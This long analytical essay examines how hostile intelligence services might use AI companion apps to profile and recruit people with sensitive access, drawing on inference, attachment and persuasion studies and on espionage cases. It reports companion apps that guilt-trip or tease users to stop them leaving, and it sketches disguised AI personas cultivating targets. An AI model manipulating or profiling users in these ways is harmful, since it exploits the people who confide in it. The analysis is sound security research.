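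Burgess thought the team's "cut and paste" messages were a weakness because they gave recipients a reason to be suspicious. People who send hundreds of requests a day have little time to study each recipient. A language model can read everything each recipient has posted and tailor a message to them, although whether tailored messages persuade better is a separate question. The model's ability to read those posts matters more for finding and assessing targets than its ability to write messages.

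### What a model can infer from text

People reveal facts about themselves without stating them. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left lane at many intersections. A language model can make that inference and combine it with dozens of other clues.

*Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues, drew attention to this ability. The researchers gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the right answer was among its first three guesses about 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that it was 240 times faster than human investigators, at a hundredth of the cost. The answers counted as correct came from people who had read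 the same profiles, so the test mostly measured whether a model could match a careful human reader, and the larger change for an intelligence service was the greater speed and lower cost.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) points to photographs as another source of personal information. In April 2025, people uploaded pictures of dim bars and ordinary street corners to ChatGPT, which often worked out where the pictures were taken. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tests whether a model can establish one attribute at a time, such as age, income, occupation or birthplace, from a small set of a user's texts. The model must cite concrete clues, avoid stereotypes and answer "Unknown" if the texts do not support a conclusion. This is a harder test than asking for a best guess, and closer to what a careful investigator would need.

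*InferPriv* (2026) studies how messages from AI assistants that remember their users can reveal private facts without stating them. A second model receives one outgoing message, without the user's stored memories or the original task, and has up to three guesses at the private fact behind it. Suppose an assistant asks a colleague to keep every Tuesday and Thursday afternoon free of meetings. The message doesn't mention an illness, but a reader might suspect that the user is having regular medical treatment.

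Many people use a nickname when they write about private matters, so their real names are often missing. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents could find those names. In the hardest setting, an agent started with only an anonymous profile, searched the web, listed possible people and weighed the evidence for each. The paper reports that the best agents were already reasonably capable of doing this without help. It also tested the reverse task, finding a known person's pseudonymous accounts, which an intelligence service with a list of 35,000 professional profiles would want to do.

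Personality is harder to infer than a home town. Psychologists usually describe it with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models estimate personality from 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the estimates with a ten-item questionnaire that each person had filled in during the same session. They concluded that the models' ability was still limited and called for caution in psychological and clinical use. A ten-item questionnaire is a crude measure, and the models, which included GPT-4.1 Mini, are now well behind the best. But the models struggled even though the interviews were much closer than Reddit posts to what people tell a companion.

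A chatbot has an advantage over a model that reads a finished transcript because it can ask another question. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) examines this by comparing Big Five scores from a guided conversation with those from a standard 50-item questionnaire. Participants also say whether the profile seems accurate. Their agreement would be weak evidence, because people readily accept vague, flattering descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

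The best-known evidence on detecting distress from people's writing predates today's chatbots. In *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues studied the posts of 683 hospital patients, 114 of whom had a diagnosis of depression. Given one patient from each group, and using only posts written before the diagnosis, their software would rate the depressed patient as more likely to be depressed about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is far too unreliable for diagnosis, but it suggests that signs of distress can appear in someone's writing before they appear in an official record.

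### What a companion learns that a profile leaves out

People write public profiles for employers and colleagues, but they confide in an AI companion that feels like a friend. The table compares what each record is likely to contain, based on how people use the two rather than on measurement.

| What a recruiter might want to know | Public professional profile | Months of companion chat |
|---|---|---|
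| Access | Employer, job title, sometimes the clearance itself | Often vague at first, clearer as the user talks about projects and colleagues |
| Grievance | Very little, since future employers may read it | Complaints about a manager or a missed promotion, with dates |
| Loneliness | Almost nothing | Who the user sees, and how often they talk to the companion late at night |
| Debt | At most a hint, such as a search for work | Worries about bills before any court or credit record shows them |
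| Sexual life | Nothing | Fantasies, affairs and orientation |
| Work routine | Employer's location and perhaps a job pattern | Shifts, travel and exhaustion, along with the time of every message |

The profile is better than the chat for finding people but worse for assessing them. Someone with both could start with a list of clearance holders and look for their conversations, or search the conversations for signs of sensitive work.

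Chats become more revealing over time. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research showing that leakage of personal attributes can accumulate over repeated interactions, and notes that ordinary remarks may reveal unexpected things in combination. For example, forty complaints about a boss over six months, the last ten mentioning a lawyer, show a crisis developing in a way that a single complaint would not. Herbig's two-stage account suggests that this period matters most.

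*Beyond PII* (2025) reports earlier findings that a chatbot's humanlike manner and persuasiveness make users likely to disclose more than they intend. Some users try to remove sensitive details before sending a message, but they often miss some because the work is tedious. Browser extensions can flag a name or an address, but a remark that is revealing only when combined with earlier ones is much harder to catch.

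### Who can read the conversations

Researchers found the leaks that 404 Media and teiss reported. Researchers who find leaked data usually cannot tell whether someone else had already found it.

A 2024 breach of Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" site, exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with the prompts their owners had written to generate images, according to the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned. Many of the prompts were highly sexual. An email address can link such a prompt directly to a named person, and a work address would also reveal that person's employer.

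A controller can get users' conversations without stealing them. Most of the privacy policies that Brigham and colleagues found allowed the company to collect conversations, so users of those apps had agreed to this, at least formally. A policy also binds only the company that wrote it, and governments can override it.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the security services. It also requires them to keep secret whatever they know of state intelligence work, so a company that handed over a user's chats could not lawfully tell her. The law does not show that any companion company has received such a demand. American companies must also hand over stored messages when a court validly orders it, so the practical difference for someone with a clearance is which government could read them. The American companies can challenge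 the order before a judge.

### Errors, false selves and unusable knowledge

Even an accurate model makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose one user in a hundred has sensitive access, and a model correctly classifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. Among a million users, it would pick out 9,000 of the 10,000 who have access, along with 99,000 who do not. Only about one in twelve people on its list would have access. Those errors would do serious harm if an employer used the list to decide whom to distrust. They would matter much less to a spy service, because checking people again takes little effort and those wrongly selected may never know.

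A more awkward problem for the service is that people do not always write as themselves, since companion apps invite role-play. A user who describes an affair with a colleague may be confessing or writing fiction, and one who claims to command a submarine may never have served in the navy. Professional profiles are also unreliable, because people exaggerate their importance to impress employers. A false identity can also be a trap set by counterintelligence. In late 2023, Burgess said, the leader of the foreign team targeting Australia spent time grooming a promising contact who turned out to be an ASIO officer.

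Even an accurate profile may be useless. Most people in debt would never sell a secret, and knowing about the debt does not identify the few who would. An attacker could also use the same information to threaten to expose someone's private life, but that has its own difficulties.

Intimate knowledge is also hard for a stranger to use openly. A recruiter who mentions a target's divorce in his first message reveals that he has read things he should not have, and the target may well report him. A companion can bring up the divorce without causing alarm because the user told it about the divorce.

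## Building trust and dependence

Users will tell a companion about their divorce only if they want to talk to it, and whoever controls the companion benefits only while they keep coming back. Spy services had to win this kind of trust long before chatbots existed, and some did it through love affairs.

### Romeo agents

During the Cold War, East Germany's foreign intelligence service sent men to court West German women with access to secrets, many of them single secretaries in government offices in Bonn. The press called these men Romeo agents. Markus Wolf, who ran the service for more than 30 years, described the method in his memoir *Man Without a Face* (1997).

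In 1968, Gabriele Gast, a West German doctoral student, went to Karl-Marx-Stadt for her research, where she met and fell in love with a man who worked for the Stasi, the ministry to which Wolf's service belonged. She did not join the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, until 1973, so the relationship had lasted five years before she had access to BND secrets. She rose to a senior post analyzing the Soviet bloc and spied until her arrest in 1990.

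In another case from Wolf's memoir, an agent posing as a Danish journalist courted a Catholic interpreter at NATO's military headquarters in France. She believed she was helping Denmark. Misleading a target about whom they are helping is called a false flag. When guilt made her want to confess, Wolf's service provided a fake priest.

These operations depended on physical presence. The men took holidays with the women and talked about marriage, and somebody had to collect the documents. The work was slow and expensive, since one agent might spend years on one woman while living under a false name. It also left traces in residents' registration records. In the 1970s, West German counterintelligence began searching these records for people whose histories looked like those of planted agents, and East Germany had to withdraw some of its people. In most of the famous cases the courtship worked,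 so they give little idea of how often it failed.

### David Slater's dating-site contact

David Slater gave away secrets much faster, to someone he messaged on a dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, was a civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command in Nebraska. According to the Justice Department's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, he attended highly classified briefings on Russia's war against Ukraine and passed on some of what he heard, including information about military targets and Russian capabilities.

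The conspiracy lasted from about February to April 2022. The Justice Department's indictment quotes messages from the contact. On March 7 she asked whether a published American claim about Russian troops was reliable, and on March 11 she asked what the screens in his "special room" showed. By March 15, less than three weeks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, she was calling him her "secret informant love" and noting that he had told her about a NATO train journey before Ukrainian news reported it.

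Slater's training had covered counterintelligence awareness and handling classified information, Courthouse News reported. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, almost two years after the messages stopped. A judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and a $25,000 fine, according to AP's *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025).

Slater's case shows that a target can disclose secrets within weeks to someone known only through text. Physical presence mattered less than it had in Bonn because Slater knew the information and could type it. But he may have been unusually easy to approach, since he was already on a dating site and the war gave him a sympathetic reason to help. Prosecutors described the contact only as someone claiming to be a Ukrainian woman, so she may have been a spy, a swindler or who she said she was.

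A language model could have written the messages Slater received. But Slater thought he was helping a woman in a war zone, and someone who knows that a companion is software has no such person to help. The experiments on companions mostly test whether people become attached to software at all, which is an earlier step.

### How attachment forms

Memory, constant availability and sycophancy all make a companion easy to confide in. A companion can also volunteer made-up worries and experiences, and people tend to confide in those who seem to have confided in them. In a few users, sycophancy may also worsen AI-associated delusions, which are delusional beliefs that arise or grow during long chatbot use.

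*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a review of how people respond to chatbots, covers some of the earlier evidence. Skjuve and colleagues (2022) followed users over time and found that their trust and self-disclosure deepened. Xie and Pentina (2022) found that distressed and isolated Replika users could form attachment bonds if the companion gave them emotional support and a sense of security. Because the people in such studies chose to have a companion, the studies cannot separate the software's effect from the needs that led people to it.

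Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in a language model's internal calculations that corresponded to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings, confiding and showing interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to produce five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly.

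The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. But people who had the friendlier versions also reported about six points more sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, and this difference grew over the month even as the pleasure declined. Moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of friendliness that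 had the greatest effect.

What people talked about also mattered, in some respects more than the model's personality did.

| Average difference on a 100-point scale | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding model | Personal rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

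Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, much higher than the other measures of attachment, which averaged between 42 and 50. An affectionate personality raised it by only a few points. For security staff, this is probably the most important result in the trial, because it suggests that an ordinary assistant with no romantic persona can also get people to confide in it in personal conversations. Over the four weeks, the difference in comfort between personal and political conversations more than doubled.

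Participants easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but surprisingly, this mostly made no difference to their attachment. The friendlier versions seemed more personalized to them even without memory. A companion's memory may therefore help a controller compile a file on the user more than it strengthens the user's attachment, although a month of short chats may be too little to show the effect of years of shared history.

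To check what people said against what they did, Kirk and colleagues let them stay longer at the end to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent did. The odds of staying were about twice as high as among people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials.

About 23% of participants came to like the AI less while growing sadder to leave it, which the researchers regarded as a possible sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case of this pattern for every 11 people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking model. Using relationship-seeking AI for a month did not measurably improve emotional or social health. The average effects were modest, from a few minutes of use a day, and the pattern is not a clinical diagnosis. Every participant knew they were talking to an AI, so people can become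 attached without being deceived about that.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Time spent with a chatbot may matter more than its personality. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

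People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. The regression coefficients for daily use were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, and 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people stayed well below the worrying end of either scale. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28.

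The researchers assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so the trial cannot show that heavy use made people lonely. People who were becoming lonely may have talked to ChatGPT more. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole group. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

At the same level of use, people with voice versions were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. Fang and colleagues also found that people assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could discuss anything, whereas personal topics increased reliance in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two trials used different comparison groups, however. The British group without personal topics talked about politics, while people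 who can choose their own subject may choose what absorbs them most.

The association between loneliness and heavy use is useful to a hostile controller whichever causes the other. If loneliness leads to heavy use, then heavy use helps identify lonely people. If heavy use causes the loneliness, users gradually lose the friends who might have noticed something was wrong. A review of the earlier work also suggests that attachment is not simply harmful. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a survey by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which attachment was associated with greater well-being but also with a less clear sense of self.

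### When the user tries to leave

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user in short chats and announce that it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. Some made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret and some ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app designed by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

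The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz and 57% on Talkie, the Chinese-owned app that worried Usher, compared with 31% on Replika and 14% on Chai. Companion apps generally earn more when people stay longer, so commercial motives are enough to explain Talkie's figure, and it is not evidence of a spy operation. The manipulation also appeared after only four exchanges, before an app could have learned much about a particular user.

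De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies kept people chatting. After a 15-minute chat with an AI companion, 1,161 American adults said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who got the neutral farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. Those told that the companion had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Those who got a plea that the companion needed them stayed for 42 seconds.

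Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent after the other replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of it. Many people stayed to be polite, and three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A controller trying to cultivate an official over several years would therefore do better with a companion that let people go and was pleasant when they returned.

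### AI against human operators

Romance scams resemble espionage more than companion apps do, because the scammer builds trust in order to exploit it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* imitated the trust-building stage in a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp, with at least 15 minutes of chat a day. Participants came to trust the AI more than the human partner. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Forty-six percent did so when the AI asked, and 18% when the human asked.

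The study had only 22 participants, so this is a difference of about six people. Ten others dropped out before the end. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, so one request may have been more attractive than the other. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. The chats were platonic, and installing a free app is a trivial favor compared with handing over a secret. The AI's strength was patience, and participants described it as attentive and interested in everything they said.

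The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking victims forced to do the job. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff made first contact or built trust, both mostly through scripted text. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used AI every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft replies. None reported a fully automated scam. Trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model, but a spy service's salaried officers would not be.

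Once a victim trusted them, the junior workers had to pass the conversation to senior specialists who took the money. Interviewees considered this stage too important to leave to software because it required improvisation and close attention to the victim's resistance. Their employers already divided the work much as some intelligence analysts expect spy services to do.

### What the persuasion trials add

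Attachment keeps a person talking, but it may not change what the person thinks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and rated it again.

GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate.

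Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried three methods, and none added as much as one point. All three used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and two also used nine facts about each person, such as age and political party.

This weakens the case that a detailed profile makes a person easy to steer. It does not settle the matter for companions, because nine facts and a paragraph of reasons are far less than months of confidences, and opinions on public policy differ from loyalty to an employer. The models also could not choose when to speak, and a controller who reads a user's chats may gain more from knowing when the user is desperate than from choosing the right words.

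A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Although the debaters were paid to prepare, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Participants could also donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about seven pence more.

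The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. People rated this slower AI as more humanlike but felt less understood by it. A disguised persona that has to text like a human would lose much of the full-speed AI's advantage, though it might still match a very good human persuader.

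The effects also faded. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the later study after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect. A companion can repeat its argument every evening, but no trial has measured whether the effect builds with repetition or people just tire of the argument.

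Changing someone's opinion also differs from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to support various causes. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information on the issue was the best way to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign.

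The effect on signing appeared mainly among people who already sympathized with the cause. That fits the espionage records, in which the wish to please someone usually accompanied a stronger motive. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, and it is much harder to tell whether trust in a companion could lead to betrayal.

### Can software build the trust that spying requires?

In its "Digital Case Officer" report, SCSP claimed that AI could build rapport and trust in hundreds of developing relationships at once, which no human officer could do. But it also claimed that persuading someone to betray their country requires a kind of trust that an algorithm cannot build, and quoted Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, on the bond that allows one person to confide in another.

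SCSP's answer was to combine AI with human officers. In its fictional account of an operation in 2028, an AI system finds a frustrated foreign researcher and exchanges messages with him under a false persona for about a week. A human officer then takes responsibility for the recruitment and meets him while posing as a corporate recruiter.

The claim about numbers holds up well technically. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 2,000 people talked to AI for a month, and many became somewhat attached. But the participants were paid, and an official who receives a stranger's message has no such reason to reply. Companion apps have an advantage over the stranger in SCSP's story because their users come to them willingly.

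SCSP's claim about trust is too broad, because a user can believe that software understands him even if it feels no empathy. SCSP listed empathy among the qualities that AI cannot reproduce, yet people in the donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than professional canvassers, and participants in the simulated scam trusted the AI more than the human partner.

A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. Someone risking prison needs to believe that another party can protect him, pay him or get his family out, and no experiment has tested whether software can inspire that confidence. SCSP observed that a source might feel deeply betrayed if he learned he had risked his life for a machine, and that some sources may need direct human contact. The scam bosses' reluctance to automate the final stage also supports this narrower version. But their senior specialists worked at a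 distance too, so the interviews support using a skilled human at the decisive moment but don't show that a meeting is necessary. Slater's case doesn't support the need for one either.

Mulligan argues for meeting in person. He expects AI to flood digital channels with convincing fakes and perhaps weaken encryption, giving officers more reason to use old techniques such as brief encounters and dead drops, in which one person leaves an item for another to collect. He also expects human sources to become more valuable for checking which intercepted calls and documents are real. As cheap AI gives every country good technical intelligence, he argues, a country's advantage will depend more on secrets that only people can obtain.

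All of this holds even if AI persuades well. Mulligan thinks the best models already rival humans at persuasion in limited settings, and he wants case officers to use them to prepare for meetings. He is especially hopeful about tailoring messages to individuals, though the 2025 trials suggest this may add less than he expects.

Mulligan argues that when readers can't tell whether a message is persuasive because it is true or because a machine optimized it to persuade, they should give it less weight and give more weight to what people say in person. Participants in the 2026 experiments were less careful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that how often a persuader made inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied. Mulligan may therefore be right about what intelligence services should value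 and still overestimate how much a lonely target will distrust messages on a screen.

He also expects meetings to become more dangerous as AI searches camera footage and travel records for signs of espionage. If an intelligence service could hold fewer meetings safely, it would have more reason to use a companion to assess people first.

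## Moving a person from conversation to disclosure or harmful action

A person can trust an AI companion for years without giving away a secret. The additional influence a controller needs depends on what the target would have to do and how much of it he would understand.

### Three outcomes

Unwitting disclosure takes the least influence, because the person doesn't realize that anyone hostile will receive the sensitive information he reveals. For example, nobody has to persuade the trade official who confides in his companion to help a stranger, as long as he keeps talking about work.

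Getting a person to disclose information knowingly is harder than getting them to do it unknowingly, even when they are deceived about the recipient. The person understands that the information is restricted and that someone else is getting it, but is wrong about who that is. David Slater, for example, thought he was helping a woman in Ukraine. Someone in his position has to overcome his training and his fear of arrest, but he can still think of himself as loyal.

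Deliberate betrayal or sabotage is the hardest to induce, because the person knows, or strongly suspects, that he is helping an enemy or causing serious damage. Someone who starts out with a false belief about what he is doing can also reach this point, if he begins to suspect the truth and carries on.

### Tai Shen Kuo's two sources

Tai Shen Kuo, a Taiwan-born businessman in Louisiana and naturalized US citizen, collected American defense information for a Chinese official. His sources were two Defense Department employees, James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen. The FBI monitored Kuo's calls and email and recorded some of his meetings, so the case shows in unusual detail how a friend obtained secrets.

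Kuo and Fondren had been friends for years before Fondren had current secrets to give, and the order was the same with Gabriele Gast. Fondren, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, began consulting from his Virginia home in about 1998, with Kuo as his only client, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Department Official Charged with Espionage Conspiracy* (2009). In March 1999 the two men traveled to China, where Kuo introduced Fondren to the official. Fondren and the official exchanged more than 40 emails over the next 20 months, the Department of Justice reported after Fondren's trial. Fondren joined the Washington office of US Pacific Command, with a Top Secret clearance, in August 2001.

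A text-only companion could have kept up a correspondence like the one with the official, but it could not have traveled to China with Fondren or stayed in his house. Kuo was staying there when the FBI arrested him in February 2008.

Fondren sold Kuo "opinion papers" for $350 to $800 each, about what fake consulting firms now pay for the cheaper reports they buy. Prosecutors alleged that eight of the papers contained classified information. Fondren's consulting business gave him a respectable explanation for the sales. He told the FBI that the papers drew only on news reports and his own experience, and a jury later convicted him of making false statements. A companion has no obvious reason to pay its user for a paper on the Chinese military, but a disguised persona could pose as a client, and the fake consulting firms have shown that this can be done entirely online.

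Bergersen worked for the agency that manages US arms sales to other governments. Kuo was seeking subcontracts on Po Sheng, a program to modernize Taiwan's military communications, so he had a commercial reason to want documents about it. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Hourihan, describes their meetings in 2007. In April, Bergersen brought unclassified publications to Las Vegas. In May, he brought papers on a Pentagon information network to a hotel near Charleston, and Kuo wanted an unredacted copy of one planning document. By July, Kuo was asking for information on five years of planned arms sales to Taiwan, which Bergersen warned him was classified.

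Bergersen had already revealed classified information about communications security over dinner in March, at the earliest meeting in the affidavit, so the progression from harmless papers to secrets was less steady than it looks. The small requests may have accustomed him to bringing documents, but they do not explain why he first broke the rules.

A companion app that asked for an uncensored Pentagon document would reveal its hostile purpose, because a simulated friend has no use for one. But people already give general assistants files to summarize or edit, so a hostile controller of such an assistant might receive a document without asking for it.

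Kuo also spent money on Bergersen. He bought about $870 in show and concert tickets for the Las Vegas trip and let Bergersen take poker money from his wallet. In July he put a half-inch stack of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Kuo led Bergersen to believe he would become an employee or part owner of a company selling defense technology to Taiwan after he retired from government, according to the Department of Justice's *New Orleans Man Sentenced to More Than 15 Years in Prison* (2008). A companion's controller could send money, but an app can't credibly offer someone a second career. Money is not always necessary. In Herbig's data, 68% of the most recent American spies received no payment, although about a quarter of them were caught before they could pass anything on.

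The false flag made all this easier for Bergersen to accept. The Taipei Times (2008) reported that he believed his information was going to Taiwan, an American partner. Kuo had a Taiwanese passport and knew officials in Taiwan's defense ministry, and at the March dinner Bergersen asked him to share information with them. Bergersen still feared arrest, and said several times in July that he could go to jail. He also worried about the report falling into "the wrong hands", but told Kuo he knew that would not happen.

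Fondren was harder to deceive because he knew that Kuo was close to a Chinese official. The official allegedly told Kuo to make Fondren think the information was for Taiwan's military. Prosecutors said Fondren still knew it was going to an agent of a foreign government. A false flag may work even if the target only half believes it, because it gives him a more comfortable account of what he is doing.

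A false flag can work through text alone, as Slater's case showed. But Kuo's story would have survived some checking because his Taiwanese background and contacts were real. An invented persona has no real background, so it depends on the target not checking.

The most sensitive handover took place in a hotel restaurant on July 14. Bergersen let Kuo spend about an hour copying a Secret report on arms sales by hand and said he would destroy the original. He wanted "no fingerprints", and he later kept Kuo's cash out of the bank to avoid a record. Someone this cautious might refuse to type secrets into an app that stores every message. But Bergersen was not always so careful. He had discussed the classified sales figures with Kuo over the phone while the FBI was listening.

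Kuo received 188 months in prison and Bergersen received 57. The jury convicted Fondren of passing classified information in one paper and of making two false statements, but acquitted him on four other counts. The Washington Examiner's *The Blotter* (2010) reported that a judge sentenced him to three years after finding that his information had not harmed US interests.

Kuo offered friendship, money, the prospect of a job and a business reason for his questions, all at once. Friendship is the only one an AI companion could easily provide, and the record cannot show whether it would have been enough alone.

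### Iran's recruits in Israel

Iran has recruited Israelis mostly through messaging apps. According to Ynet's *Small jobs, quick cash*, its handlers message large numbers of people and often start recruits on small jobs, such as hanging flyers, before moving them on to serious ones, such as burning cars. The handlers appear to be human, but most recruits know them only online, so these cases give some idea of what can be achieved with text and money without a meeting.

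In a typical case, prosecutors indicted five Israelis aged 19 to 22 in December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* sets out the allegations. An acquaintance in Ukraine offered one of them, a student, work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity. The student then took orders from an Iranian operative on Telegram. He and his girlfriend filmed the home of a researcher who specialized in Iran, and others in the group filmed a naval base and buried bags of chlorine.

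Some of them eventually understood who they were working for. One told two others that a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, and one of them allegedly replied that they should demand more money. The false story may have helped get them started, but they did not need it to continue.

The group also shows how a handler can reach someone he would have had trouble finding himself. The student recruited a soldier who repaired armored vehicles, and the soldier sent the operative videos from his base. The soldier also asked a woman he knew in Eilat to film the naval base again, but she recognized it and refused. The operative was thus relying on trust between friends as well as on his own messages. An AI companion that talks privately to one user does not have this advantage.

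The best yearly figures come from the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, and other Israeli authorities. In 2024 they investigated 37 Israelis and indicted 27, and intelligence estimates suggested that dozens had been in contact with Iranian handlers and that Iran had targeted hundreds more, according to Israel Hayom (2024). The Jerusalem Post, citing the Shin Bet's annual report, reported that the number of plots rose by 400% in 2025, while 25 people were indicted. The two years' figures may not count quite the same people, but a large increase in Iranian effort does not seem to have produced a similar increase in prosecutable spies.

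Most of the recruits had little sensitive information to offer. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026), citing a Haaretz investigation, reported at least 70 arrests. Nearly all the suspects came from poor or marginalized backgrounds, and none had access to classified information. Other reports, however, describe suspects with military backgrounds. Fox News' *Israeli police say Iran using WhatsApp, Facebook, blackmail to recruit spies* (2026) reported that Israeli authorities arrested two air force personnel in spring 2026. JNS's *Israeli who served in secret IDF unit charged with espionage for Iran* reported that they also charged a veteran of a secret military unit, whose lawyer called the episode an "ill-conceived joke".

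A remote handler also has trouble checking what he is buying. Two brothers from Jerusalem allegedly invented military documents with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini and sold them to an Iranian agent, according to the OECD's *Israeli Brothers Used AI to Fabricate Military Intelligence for Iranian Agent* (2026). Ynet's *Israelis face espionage charges of spying for Iran, in court indictment* reported that another defendant, who was selling videos of missile damage, once sent images from a news program instead.

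Some cases were slower or involved meeting in person. Crissy (2026) writes in *Iran’s Israeli spy network* that Moti Maman, the 72-year-old suspect in the first case to draw wide attention, allegedly entered Iran twice to discuss attacks with Iranian agents. In an earlier case, an Iranian operative posed as an Iranian Jew on Facebook and kept in touch with some of his contacts over WhatsApp for several years. Some of the women involved suspected that he worked for Iran but still took his money, according to the Shin Bet's account in DW. His approach is closer to an AI companion's than the quick paid jobs are, and it shows that contact with a persona through messages can last for years, even when the target has doubts about the persona.

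### Russia's saboteurs in Europe

Russia has used similar methods to find people willing to cause damage. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, counted 151 incidents linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. It identified 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive. Many perpetrators started with simple tasks for very little pay, then moved on to bigger tasks for more money.

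These recruits were no better placed than Iran's. A quarter had criminal records, and 25 of them were 21 or younger. Many of the older ones were unemployed or in debt. They were useful to Russia because they were willing to act, and setting fire to a warehouse requires no special access. Apps were only one way they were recruited. Friends recruited some of the young people, handlers found others in prison, and some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war.

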